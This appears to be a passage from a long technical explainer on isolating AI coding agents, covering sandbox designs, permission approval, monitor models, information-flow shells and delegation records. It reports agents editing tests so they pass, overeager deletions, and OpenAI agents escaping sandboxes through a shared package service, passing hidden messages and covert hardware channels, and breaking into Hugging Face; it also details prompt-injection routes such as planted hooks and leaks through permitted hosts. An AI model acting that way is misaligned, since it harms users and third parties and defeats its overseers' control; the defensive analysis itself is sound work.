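File overhead stayed at or below 14% except when the program had to wait for each write to be safely stored. The agent's kernel keeps recently used files in memory and groups small writes before sending them, so most file operations don't wait for the other machine. Large network transfers can't avoid the wait in these ways.

The last row comes from 12 tasks, each with six runs per configuration, in which an agent used a model over the internet. The mean time rose 7% with Airlock, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. Local work alone took 33% longer, but the total rose by less because calls to the model took up more than 70% of it. The 7% is imprecise because the agent doesn't take the same number of steps every time. Tasks that mainly used the disk ran 4% faster with Airlock, probably because the agent happened to take fewer steps. These figures also leave out the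 audit log and any overhead from using a confidential machine.

### One command, each tool or the whole agent

Even a perfect boundary limits only the code inside it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox encloses only shell commands, not the file tools, hooks or MCP servers (programs that offer tools to an agent through a common protocol). This keeps the sandbox quick to start and lets Claude Code ask Alice when a command needs more access.

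But the process that asks the user for approval can also run a command without the sandbox. Anthropic says a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can lead it to do so. Anthropic's guide to isolating Claude Code says the built-in sandbox is not enough for fully unattended work.

IronClaw puts the boundary around each tool. It is a security-focused version of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage files, email and calendars and install new skills. IronClaw runs tools in WebAssembly, a format for programs that can use only the functions their host provides. According to Pirch and colleagues, a tool can access the agent's workspace and a set of permitted web addresses. This protection covers only tools that IronClaw calls directly. Tools that it reaches through an MCP server run outside WebAssembly.

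In principle, a boundary around each tool can closely follow least privilege, giving the tool only the access it needs. For example, Pirch and colleagues point out that a weather tool doesn't need access to private email. However, IronClaw offers only four broad permissions.

NVIDIA's NemoClaw instead puts an unmodified OpenClaw and its tools in a container. The configuration is part of the container's image, and the agent can't change it. Pirch and colleagues say that this design avoids most of the gaps left by a boundary around individual tools. However, the outer boundary can't give the weather tool fewer rights than the email tool. It also doesn't keep one user's data from another when both use the same agent, which is why gVisor's documentation recommends separate sandboxes for different customers.

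A sandbox around the whole agent must also give it access to more resources. Anthropic's sandbox runtime can run all of Claude Code inside Seatbelt or bubblewrap, but Claude Code then needs access to the model service and permission to write to its own configuration. An injected instruction could make Claude Code add a hook or an MCP server to that configuration. The addition would then run without a sandbox the next time Alice started Claude Code normally. The runtime blocks some of these writes by default, and Anthropic advises users to block the other paths from which Claude Code loads configuration. On Linux, the runtime makes its list of blocked files at launch, so the list doesn't cover projects the agent downloads later. Anthropic recommends reviewing such files after unattended runs.

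Claude Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, including the agent loop, the program that sends prompts to the model and carries out its replies. No process outside the machine could exempt a command from the isolation, which removed a weakness of Claude Code's design. But when the machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all, so Claude couldn't help the user find the problem. Anthropic therefore moved the loop out of the machine and left only code execution inside.

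Anthropic says this had little effect on security because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks the code can use. That is convincing for code that Claude writes and runs, but it doesn't apply to local MCP servers, which Anthropic also moved out. They had been hard to audit inside the virtual machine, updates to it could break them, and some had to communicate with databases on the host. Cowork now treats them like any other software the user installs, and a company's administrators decide which ones to allow. An injected instruction that misuses such a server can therefore have effects outside the virtual machine.

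Alice can also combine boundaries. She could run all of Claude Code in a container and keep its built-in sandbox for individual commands, though the inner sandbox needs a weaker setting if the container has no special privileges. Similarly, with Sandlock, a program that runs an agent can permanently give up some of its own rights through Landlock, and a tool server can start each tool in a separate sandbox with only the access that tool needs.

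## What isolation achieves in practice

Suppose Alice now runs her whole agent in a sandbox. The agent can see her project folder and the compilers, and it can connect only to the package registry and the model service. Her keys stay outside. This protects her well against some kinds of harm and hardly at all against others:

| Harm | File view | Network view | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted home directory | Protects everything outside the project | No effect | Loss of the project folder |
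| Stolen SSH key | Stops it if the key is hidden | Blocks sending it to unlisted hosts | Theft of secrets kept in the project |
| Altered project | No effect | No effect | All of it |
| Message to a stranger's server | Limits what the message can contain | Stops it | Messages through permitted hosts |

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports show what kinds of failure occur but are a poor guide to how often, because people are more likely to post about losing a home directory than about losing a paragraph. Of the 207 reports of actual harm or a working attack, 44% involved damaging writes, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets. Wrong actions by the model contributed to 130 of the 290 reports, and prompt injection attacks to only 21.

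### Harm by harm

In one of these reports, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`. The command line treats that character as the user's home directory, so the agent deleted the home directory. In Alice's sandbox, the same command would empty the project folder, because the view includes none of her other files. She would lose any work she had not saved elsewhere, but not her photographs or her other projects.

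The user's SSH key is safe as long as the agent's view leaves it out, but the agent can still read secrets inside the project. Many projects keep passwords and keys for testing in a file called `.env`, and agents leaked such files in some of the reports.

The network view stops the agent from contacting a stranger's server directly, but not from sending a message through a permitted service, which is how files left Claude Cowork.

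The largest gap in isolation is damage to the project itself, where the agent needs write access to do its job. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how far the harm reached, 58% involved harm only inside the project, and 42% involved something outside it. Inside the project, for example, agents replaced working code with placeholders or changed a test so that it would pass.

A copy-on-write workspace helps here, and Zhong and colleagues built a more elaborate one called YoloFS. It holds all changes until the user commits them, and after each command it shows the agent which files changed. They tried it on 11 tasks in which a routine-looking command had hidden destructive effects. Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the damage in one task, while with YoloFS it noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it mistook the changes for part of the job, so the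 original files would survive only if the user read the list of changes and rejected them.

### Comparisons with and without a sandbox

Few studies run the same attacks with and without a sandbox and count the harm. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, did this with small programming tasks. They hid instructions in material the agent would read, and counted a run as harmful if a planted secret reached a server, if the agent contacted an unauthorized server, or if a protected file changed. Their sandbox had no network access and made the protected files read-only. They also tested a rule check, which examined each action the agent proposed before it ran. The larger of their two main experiments gave these results:

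| Protection | Harmful runs under attack | Ordinary runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Rule check | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Both, with a program outside the sandbox sending approved uploads | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox also prevented harm in the smaller experiment, where it fell from 7 of 14 runs to none. However, 12 ordinary runs failed in the sandbox, all of which needed the network. Sending uploads from outside the sandbox made those tasks work again, but it also let some secrets out, because the rules checked the destination and not the contents. Alice's sandbox also has permitted destinations, so the last row is a better guide to her situation than the row with no harm.

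These counts are small and come from one model, and each task ran twice, so the runs are not independent. The agent did no harm in two thirds of the attack runs even without protection, so those runs provide little evidence about the sandbox. Some refusals came from checks in the agent program rather than the sandbox. A follow-up with OpenShell left those checks out, and harm still fell from 10 of 12 runs to none.

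Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, assumed that the attacker already controls the agent completely, and found much weaker protection. All 74 of Commey's scripted attacks succeeded against an agent with no protection, and 66 still succeeded against one with a list of permitted tools, commands and hosts. Adding a sandbox like those in current coding agents reduced that to 56.

That sandbox covered only the commands the agent started. They had no network access and could write only to the project and a temporary folder, but they could read the whole disk. Ten of the successful attacks came from the agent program itself, which ran outside the sandbox. In another eight, the agent left a file in the project that one of the developer's own tools would later run or follow. The sandbox did better against attacks in which a command had to act outside the project. Commey also reproduced ten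 publicly disclosed incidents, and the sandbox stopped the four that worked this way.

Commey's own design puts the whole agent in a sandbox whose only exit leads to a trusted program. That program identifies the file, command or server a request would actually affect before deciding whether to allow it. Only two attacks succeeded, both by sending a disguised secret to a permitted server, and the design held 14 others for a person to review. It completed 43 of 46 single operations but only four of seven longer workflows, partly because programs in the sandbox can't start other programs, which many builds and test suites need to do.

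Commey chose the attacks, and many of them target weaknesses that the new design is meant to fix, so the figure of 56 is not a forecast that three quarters of attacks will get past an ordinary sandbox. In both studies, the result depended heavily on what the boundary enclosed and which exits it left open.

Evidence of what isolation achieves in practice is rare. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark. Published tests often check only whether a sandbox enforces its own rules, as Sandlock's ten checks did. There seems to be no trial comparing the damage done over several months when developers worked with a sandbox and without one.

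### Asking the user

Alice could instead approve each action herself. In Anthropic's usage data, users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and by August 2026 the rate had risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe and deserve approval, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Testing whether people notice dangerous commands requires showing them some.

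Anthropic tested 1,053 paid testers by replacing the real command in one permission request, partway through a coding session, with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of them rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so Alice might do better on her own computer. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was making an automatic alternative the default. Still, people would have to be several times more careful on their own computers for approval to be a strong defence.

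Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approve at least one kind of action without looking closely. Of those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% said the same. Reading the code doesn't replace checking the actions, because a command that copies a key to another server may leave no trace in the code.

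A sandbox reduces permission prompts because commands can run inside it without approval. Anthropic found 84% fewer prompts in its internal usage. Having fewer prompts might also lead people to read the remaining ones more carefully, but this figure only counts interruptions at one company. It doesn't measure how carefully people read or how much harm the sandbox prevented.

### Asking another model

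Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval requests with a second model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. This model blocks actions that seem dangerous and that the user has not authorized. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't mislead it.

Anthropic designed auto mode mainly to guard against honest mistakes and overeager behaviour. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) defines overeager behaviour as going beyond what the user authorized on a harmless task. For example, an agent asked to "clean up old branches" might delete branches on the shared server as well as on the user's computer.

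The figure of about 17% missed comes from 52 real overeager actions by agents at Anthropic, about nine of which auto mode would have let through, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out actions that nobody noticed, because it includes only those that an employee refused or somebody flagged later. Anthropic used the same 52 actions to tune the system, which probably makes the result look somewhat better than it would on new cases.

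In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Auto mode did better on 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, missing 5.7%. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In the later study with paid testers, auto mode stopped 89% of the dangerous commands.

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, found a miss rate well above 17% on tasks that deliberately left unclear how far the agent was allowed to go. One important reason was that auto mode did not check edits to files in the project, which Anthropic allows because the user can review them afterwards. For Alice, this means that neither auto mode nor the sandbox stops the agent from making unwanted changes to the project.

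Auto mode and the sandbox otherwise fail in different ways. If auto mode misses 17% of overeager actions and the misses are independent, an agent that attempts four such actions has about an even chance of getting at least one through. The sandbox applies fixed rules without inferring what Alice meant. It blocks every attempt to delete files outside the project, but it also lets the agent delete the whole project. Anthropic says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high, and elsewhere recommends using it as one layer inside a sandbox.

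Anthropic's main argument for putting the sandbox first is a phishing exercise in which Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same, and concludes that only limits on files and outgoing traffic would have prevented the leak.

This is a sound inference about what such limits would do, but the 25 runs did not test them. With the default settings of Claude Code's sandbox, Claude could still have read the file, and the sandbox would have asked the person fooled by the email whether to allow the unknown host. The limits would have worked only if they already hid the file or refused unlisted hosts without asking. "Only" may also be too strong now, because Anthropic has since designed auto mode to refuse to send secrets outside even when the user requests it. But a model still has to recognize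 each attempt, and it will sometimes fail.

### Who uses a sandbox

A sandbox protects users only when it is on. Zhong and colleagues compared six widely used coding agents. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot left the sandbox off by default. Codex and Cursor turned it on by default but could offer to rerun a failed command outside it. OpenCode had no sandbox. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, also found that OpenCode relies on permission rules instead.

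Prasakis's survey gives a rough idea of how common sandboxes are among agent users. Of the 68 agent users among its 80 respondents, 26 (38%) were using a sandbox at the time, seven had stopped using one and 35 had never used one. A third of the agent users worked in security, so Prasakis expects sandbox use to be lower among developers in general.

Seven of the 35 respondents who had "never" used a sandbox gave as a reason that the one built into their agent was sufficient. If they had it turned on, the share of respondents who use sandboxes rises to 49%, though some may only have assumed it was on. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 53% said they restrict their agent's access, but that can mean much less than using a sandbox.

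Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 hadn't considered it, which was the most common reason. Eleven knew of no good option, and nine thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Current and former users complained most about setting up their tools again, getting network connections to work, and sharing files with the sandbox.

Isolation can fail to protect users when the sandbox does not fit the work. Zhong and colleagues linked 41 of their 290 reports to this mismatch. Some sandboxes blocked test suites and builds, and repeated offers to run the failed commands outside the sandbox led users to turn it off. Others did not prevent the harm because it took place inside the boundary.

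Prasakis designed SideKernel around these complaints. It runs Claude Code on a Mac inside a small virtual machine that has its own Linux kernel, and one short command starts it. The current folder and the user's Claude Code skills and plugins appear inside automatically. If the agent starts a web server, the user can open it in a browser without changing any settings. The user can save installed packages for the next session. The agent can ask for files outside the folder, and the user decides in a window outside the sandbox. Claude's own credentials stay outside the virtual machine, and a proxy on the Mac adds them to requests.

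Some of this convenience weakens security, as Prasakis acknowledges. The agent can read or destroy anything in the shared folder, and a malicious one could offer a harmful service on the Mac's local network address. A single switch blocks all outside traffic except to Anthropic's service. Users can't permit other hosts individually, so Alice would have to give her agent access to the whole internet to let it download one package.

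In a comparison of five sandboxes, SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19 of 23 features related to the complaints, and the other three had 12. Prasakis wrote both SideKernel and the tests, and SideKernel has had no formal security review. The tests check whether a feature exists, so they don't measure whether an easier sandbox would persuade the 21 people who had never considered using one.

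## What isolation leaves open

Even if a sandbox is switched on, suits the work and enforces all its rules, Alice's agent may still do harm. It can misuse a resource its view includes, or leave a file that a program outside the sandbox later runs. If it is allowed to read private data and contact a server, it can send the data to that server. If several sandboxes share a service, agents that should be separate may interact through it. All of this can happen without a fault in the kernel, the proxy or the virtual machine.

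### Harm within the rules

Sandboxing controls whether an agent can reach a resource but not what the agent may do there, according to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). CoSAI gives the example of an agent that handled gym reservations, whose limits specified which service it could call but not whose reservations it could act on. Rules about hosts and methods would not have helped, because a request to change one's own reservation probably differs from a request to change a stranger's only in the reservation number.

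A more precise rule could cover the gym. Rules are less useful when the difference lies in the reason for an action, because the kernel receives the same system call either way. Alice's agent does good work if it deletes a test because the feature it covered no longer exists, but it hides a bug if it deletes the same test because the test keeps failing.

Whether an action is safe can also depend on what the agent did earlier. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fetching a public web page, which is usually harmless, but not if the page's address contains confidential data. A fixed allowlist must either permit the server or refuse it, so it is too loose for some requests or too strict for others.

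### Files that run later

Files that the agent leaves behind, such as git hooks or the task files of some code editors, can later run outside the sandbox with all of Alice's rights. Of the 19 prompt-injection attacks that Kim and colleagues wrote for their experiments, 11 tried to change such a file.

A sandbox can make the known files read-only. Kim and colleagues modelled one on Claude Code's settings, with lists of blocked files and permitted hosts. As a worst case, they assumed that once the model had read the hidden instructions, the attacker controlled everything it wrote. The sandbox stopped 36 of 39 attack runs. The three runs that succeeded were repetitions of one attack, which planted a task file for an editor. The block list included such a file in the working folder, so the planted one was presumably somewhere else.

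A block list can't cover the project's own code, because Alice wants the agent to change it. She could test the fix inside the sandbox, where any harmful change would be contained. But the code eventually has to leave the sandbox, perhaps when a colleague downloads it or the company installs it on a server. From then on, safety depends on whether somebody noticed the harmful lines.

### Lampson's confinement problem

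In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson, a computer scientist then at Xerox, described the problem of data leaving a restricted program. A customer wants to run a service that somebody else wrote. The service needs some of the customer's private data, and the customer wants to be sure that it won't pass the data to the service's owner. Ordinary access rules keep the service away from the customer's other files, but they don't control what it does with the data it legitimately receives. Lampson called a program confined if it cannot pass information to anyone except its caller.

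Alice has the same problem with her project. The agent has to read the code, but she doesn't want the code to reach a stranger. Lampson divided the possible leaks into three kinds of channel.

A storage channel is anything the service can write and another program can read, immediately or later. In the simplest case, the service copies the customer's data to a temporary file, and the service's owner collects the file afterwards. Two of Alice's sandboxes would have a storage channel between them if both could write to the same package cache.

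A legitimate channel is one that the service needs for its work. In Lampson's example, the customer expects the service to send a bill, but the service can choose an amount whose digits encode some of the private data. Every request that Alice's agent is permitted to make is a legitimate channel in this sense. Files left Claude Cowork this way, through an approved domain. Even read-only access is enough to leak data, because a server can record the address of each page a visitor requests. Kim and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's agents, with permission only to read the web, wrote to a public wiki and used it to communicate with other agents.

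A covert channel passes information through something not meant for communication. Lampson's service could send a message by varying how heavily it used the computer, and another program could read the message by measuring how fast its own work ran.

Lampson also proposed rules for closing the channels. A program that cannot call any other program is fully isolated, but few useful services can work that way. If a program does call others, each of them must be trustworthy or confined too. The customer must also decide what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. Charging a fixed price would prevent the service from sending data through the bill. To hide the load on the computer, the system might have to slow the service down or generate pointless disk activity. Lampson expected this to be inefficient, so for customers who could accept some leakage, he suggested limiting how much information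 a covert channel can carry.

Covert channels still exist between modern sandboxes. In a test in October 2026, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages between separate small virtual machines with no network and no shared files, using effects on the hardware they shared, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), adds that the researchers had asked the agents to communicate and, in most of these tests, had also suggested a channel or supplied a way to encode messages. In another test, the agents received only a broad list of weaknesses and worked out the rest. Most of the channels were slow and hard to use. The test is evidence of what such agents can do when asked, but it provides little evidence of how often they would try it on their own.

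A slow channel is a poor way to steal a whole project but may be fast enough to steal a key. At one bit per second, a 256-bit key would take just over four minutes to send. Covert channels are still a minor concern for Alice, because an attacker who controls her agent can send data much faster through the permitted hosts. They matter more to an organization that has already closed the easier channels.

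### A package service shared by many sandboxes

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes during tests of how well they could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an arrangement much like Alice's. Each agent had its own container, and many of the containers had no general internet access. The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let the containers use an internal package service that could download them from the internet. Many of the containers used the same credential for this service.

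Agents could both read from and write to the service, so they left notes there for one another. The shared credential allowed this, so they didn't need to exploit a security flaw. It also made it harder to tell which agent had done what. In Lampson's terms, the service was a storage channel between otherwise separate containers. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research and found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated this way.

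The service also gave the agents a way out, because it had the internet access they lacked and they found flaws that let them send their own requests through it. While looking for answers to their test, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. There they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained credentials and some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

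OpenAI had already repaired the service once. After the agents' activity crashed it, OpenAI took it offline on July 5, removed the shared credential from new tasks, blocked the known flaws and rebuilt the service. By July 8 the agents had found new ways to leave messages and reach the internet. The repair had closed particular routes, but many sandboxes still shared one service with outside access.

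These agents were not typical, because OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability and the test required them to exploit software. However, the first message came in May, when an agent on an unrelated task asked whether anyone had a data file it was missing. Impossible tasks seem to have played a large part. During the July incident, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a group of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Alice's agent might also start testing the limits of its view if it can't finish its work within them.

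Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, recounts the incident in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* and emphasizes more ordinary failures. Green notes that one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent posting messages in late May and did nothing. When OpenAI rebuilt the service in July, it did not patch a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. These failures make the incident an imperfect test of whether sandboxing is sufficient. This sandbox, with this service and such a slow response, was not sufficient. A better-run sandbox might have done better, and OpenAI has since tried to build one.

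### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first paused the model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let each kind of work resume only when it met stricter requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and the technical report describe the main changes:

- Untrusted code from models has to run in virtual machines.
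- Two independent sets of network controls apply, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster, so that breaking into one workload or service should not be enough to reach the internet.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes share, and has reduced the rights that programs hold permanently.
- OpenAI's own models regularly attack the boundaries to look for weaknesses.
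- Automated monitors examine the agents' reasoning and actions, with the aim of alerting staff within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious.

The changes to the network and the shared services address the gap most directly. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it watches. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve the monitors' detection of this sort of behaviour.

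Despite the early changes, another agent reached the internet from a training sandbox in September and ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the following month OpenAI ended internet access for its most advanced models during training. The models now practise browsing in an offline imitation of the web. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also describes large-scale tests of the new boundaries, in which its strongest models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks.

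OpenAI has also built a central system for stopping models, described in its *Control Room*. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and also halts output if the system itself fails. The 35 seconds can't be compared directly with the two and a half hours in September, because they don't include the time that people or monitors need to notice a problem and decide to stop the model.

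Alice can copy part of the offline approach by downloading the packages before the agent starts. The agent then doesn't need the registry, and the only remaining connection is to the model service. This won't work if the agent turns out to need a package she didn't expect.

### Splitting a task into stages

Prompt injection is most dangerous when an agent has three powers at once: it can read private data, it reads untrusted content, and it can contact the outside world. Wang and Zheng use a common name for this combination, the "lethal trifecta". Taking away any one of the powers blocks the usual theft. Without private data, there is nothing to steal. Without untrusted content, the attacker has no way to instruct the agent. Without outside contact, the agent can't deliver what it has read. (It can still damage the project, and it can still make mistakes that no attacker asked for.)

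A sandbox around the whole agent often can't remove any of them, because the task needs all three. Alice's agent may have to read a stranger's bug report, edit private code and ask a server for a package. Wang and Zheng let users divide a task into stages. Each stage runs in its own sandbox, with separate rules for files and the network, and passes its output to the next through a pipe, a one-way connection between programs. One stage might read the private project with no network access, while another contacts a server but gets only the project data sent through the pipe. The kernel enforces this separation, so it doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

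The pipe between stages can still carry hidden instructions or private data. If a stage that reads the bug report writes a summary for the stage that edits the project, the summary may repeat instructions hidden in the report. If a stage with private data passes its results to a stage with a network connection, the results may contain that data. Splitting the task means that only what goes through the pipe has to be checked, which is easier than checking everything an agent does but still has to be done well.

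Dual-model designs deal with part of this. In a pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, one model plans the work and uses the tools but never sees untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Its answer goes into a variable, which the planning model can refer to by name without seeing the contents. For example, the planning model can tell a program to save `$SUMMARY` to a file without reading any instructions the summary contains.

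CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, uses a planning model to turn the user's request into a short program before the system reads any untrusted material. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before it calls a tool. If Alice asks CaMeL to send a document to Bob, an instruction inside the document can't add a step that sends it to someone else.

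Such a design protects the plan better than it protects the values in it. If the program looks up Bob's address in an untrusted email, the attacker can supply a false one, and only the policy can then stop the message. The planning model also can't respond freely to text it doesn't see, which seriously restricts debugging, where the next step usually depends on the latest error message. Kim and colleagues point out that such systems have mostly relied on tools with predictable effects, such as sending an email. A single shell command, however, can start many programs and open files that aren't named in it.

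### Tracking information through shell commands

Kim and colleagues designed Flowsh, a shell for agents, to solve that difficulty. It tracks what each command actually reads and determines, after the command runs or just before a network request, whether the result may leave the sandbox. This is a form of information-flow control, which labels data and carries the labels along as programs use it.

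Each label records whether the data comes from a trusted source and who may read it. When a command combines several inputs, the result is untrusted if any input was untrusted, and only people who may read every input may read the result. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read a report based on both.

For each command, Flowsh does the following:

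1. It starts with the label of everything the model has read so far in the session.
2. It runs the command in a bubblewrap sandbox. A monitor in the kernel records which files the command opens, and Flowsh adds their labels.
3. A proxy handles all network traffic. Before it forwards a request, Flowsh compares the label so far with the rules for that server. If the request may go ahead, Flowsh also adds the server's own label, since the command is about to receive data from it.
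4. OverlayFS holds the command's file changes in a separate layer. When the command ends, Flowsh applies the changes if the rules permit them and otherwise asks the user.
5. Flowsh puts the final label on the command's output and on each changed file. It stores file labels with the files, so they still apply in a new session.

Kim and colleagues write the label of a command as

$$\ell_{sh} = \ell_{ctx} \sqcup \ell_{arg} \sqcup \bigsqcup_{f \in F} \ell(f) \sqcup \bigsqcup_{e \in E} \ell(e)$$

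Here $\ell_{ctx}$ is the label of what the model has read, $\ell_{arg}$ is the label of any variables in the command, $F$ is the set of files the command opened, and $E$ is the set of servers it contacted. The operator $\sqcup$ combines labels as described above.

In the experiments, a command could send data to a server if all the command's inputs were trusted or if the server's owner had permission to read the data. Suppose Alice's agent reads a stranger's bug report with a hidden instruction to send Alice's test passwords to a server. The report makes the agent's label untrusted. When a command opens the password file, the command's label also becomes private, so the proxy refuses the request. If the agent had read nothing untrusted, Flowsh would have let it send the same file. The rule is meant to stop attackers from influencing what data leaves, and it doesn't catch the model's own mistakes.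 Users can choose a stricter rule, which would probably mean more requests for approval.

### What Flowsh achieved and what it cost

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh on 17 office tasks, such as planning a week from messages and a calendar, and on the 89 command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench benchmark. They ran each task three times with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and compared Flowsh with three sandboxes. The lax one allowed everything, the standard one was the sandbox based on Claude Code, and the strict one made files read-only and allowed connections only to package registries.

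In one setting, an ideal approver refused every action that an attack had influenced and approved the rest. In the other, nobody was available to approve actions.

| Measurement | Lax | Standard | Strict | Flowsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With an ideal approver** | | | | |
| Office tasks completed | 96% | 76% | 47% | 88% |
| Approval requests per completed office task | 6.7 | 5.7 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Terminal-Bench tasks completed | 78% | 64% | 2% | 68% |
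| Approval requests per completed Terminal-Bench task | 9.7 | 10.0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **With no approver** | | | | |
| Office tasks completed | 94% | 76% | 47% | 59% |
| Terminal-Bench tasks completed | 78% | 65% | 2% | 62% |
| Successful attacks | 51 of 51 | 3 of 39 | 0 of 39 | 0 of 40 |

No attack could succeed with the ideal approver, so the useful result is the number of requests. Flowsh made far fewer than the lax and standard sandboxes. In 39 of 45 attack runs, its first request was about the attack itself, so the approver had not already answered a series of harmless requests. That should help real users, who are far less careful than the ideal approver. But Kim and colleagues didn't test Flowsh with people, and they say it remains unverified whether its explanations lead to better decisions.

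With no approver, Flowsh stopped every attack but completed fewer office tasks than the standard sandbox. Most of the loss came from runs that needed both untrusted and private data, of which it completed only 6 of 27. It completed all 24 runs that involved only trusted data or only public data. The agent comes closest to having all three dangerous powers when it needs both untrusted and private data. Flowsh can identify these tasks much more precisely than a fixed sandbox, but someone still has to decide whether each blocked action is safe.

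Flowsh also makes commands slower. Short commands in a speed test took between 0.4 and 1 second each, compared with less than 0.1 second in the lax sandbox. Whole tasks took 17–34% longer and used 17–55% more tokens, the units of text that determine what a model costs to run. Flowsh ends every process when its command finishes, so an agent can't leave a web server running while it tests a page. This caused 21 of the 86 failures on Terminal-Bench in the setting with an approver.

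Flowsh's labels are fairly crude. A command that opens a private file counts as having read all of it, even if it read nothing. Flowsh gives every page from a server the same label, so it treats a trusted colleague's code on GitHub the same as a stranger's comment there. These simplifications mostly cause unnecessary refusals.

A wrong label can do more damage. In the Terminal-Bench runs, Flowsh treated package registries as trusted. With that setting, if Alice's agent downloaded a library with a hidden instruction in its description, Flowsh would not change the agent's label to untrusted and would let it send her private files to any server.

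Flowsh leaves the other gaps at least partly open. It protects git hooks and similar files from untrusted commands, but in the experiments it let those commands change anything else in the working folder, including code that Alice will later run. Its labels have no effect when she runs that code in her own terminal, because only Flowsh reads them. It also tracks only files and network traffic, so it would probably not detect a covert channel through shared hardware.

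## Passing limited authority from user to agent to sub-agent

A private namespace limits what Alice's agent can reach but doesn't establish whom the agent is acting for. *Delegation as an OS Primitive* (2026) starts from this gap. The gap hardly matters while everything happens on Alice's computer, because she knows which agents she started. It matters once the agent asks another party to do something, such as a bank, GitHub or a second agent that runs the tests. The bank's computer can't examine the agent's namespace, but it has to decide whether Alice authorized the request.

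### A five-part record

*Delegation as an OS Primitive* proposes a record with five parts: actor, delegator, scope, confirmation and provenance. The delegator is the person or agent on whose behalf another agent acts. Suppose Alice asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice for $480. The record might then contain:

| Part | Question | Entry for the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Which program is acting? | Alice's payment agent, today's session |
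| Delegator | For whom? | Alice |
| Scope | What may it do? | Make one payment of up to $480 to the supplier by Friday |
| Confirmation | What needs approval first? | Alice approves the account number |
| Provenance | Where did the request come from? | Alice's instruction and an invoice that arrived by email |

A private view can supply part of the scope. It can include a connection to the bank and leave out Alice's other accounts, but it can't impose the $480 limit unless a program behind the connection checks amounts. The operating system identifies the actor by a process number, which the bank can't interpret. A namespace has no way to record the delegator, the confirmation or the provenance.

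The record also has to be hard to forge. If the agent could write it, an injected instruction could make the agent raise the limit or name a different delegator.

### The compiler with two sources of authority

Knowing who delegated authority to a program does not determine which rights the program should use for a particular request. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the original account of the Fortran compiler, which ran at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. While handling a user's request, the compiler overwrote the file that held the company's billing records. It needed to write only its statistics file, but Tymshare had given it the right to write any file in its own directory, which also held the billing file.

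Hardy considers the checks the compiler could have made. The compiler could not refuse every file in another directory, because users had good reasons to put output there. It could not refuse files in its own directory either, since some users might have legitimate access to it. A list of sensitive files would have needed updating whenever somebody added another such file.

Tymshare then added a system call that let the compiler choose between its own authority and the user's. Some programs soon turned out to need more than two authorities, and some rights had nothing to do with files. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

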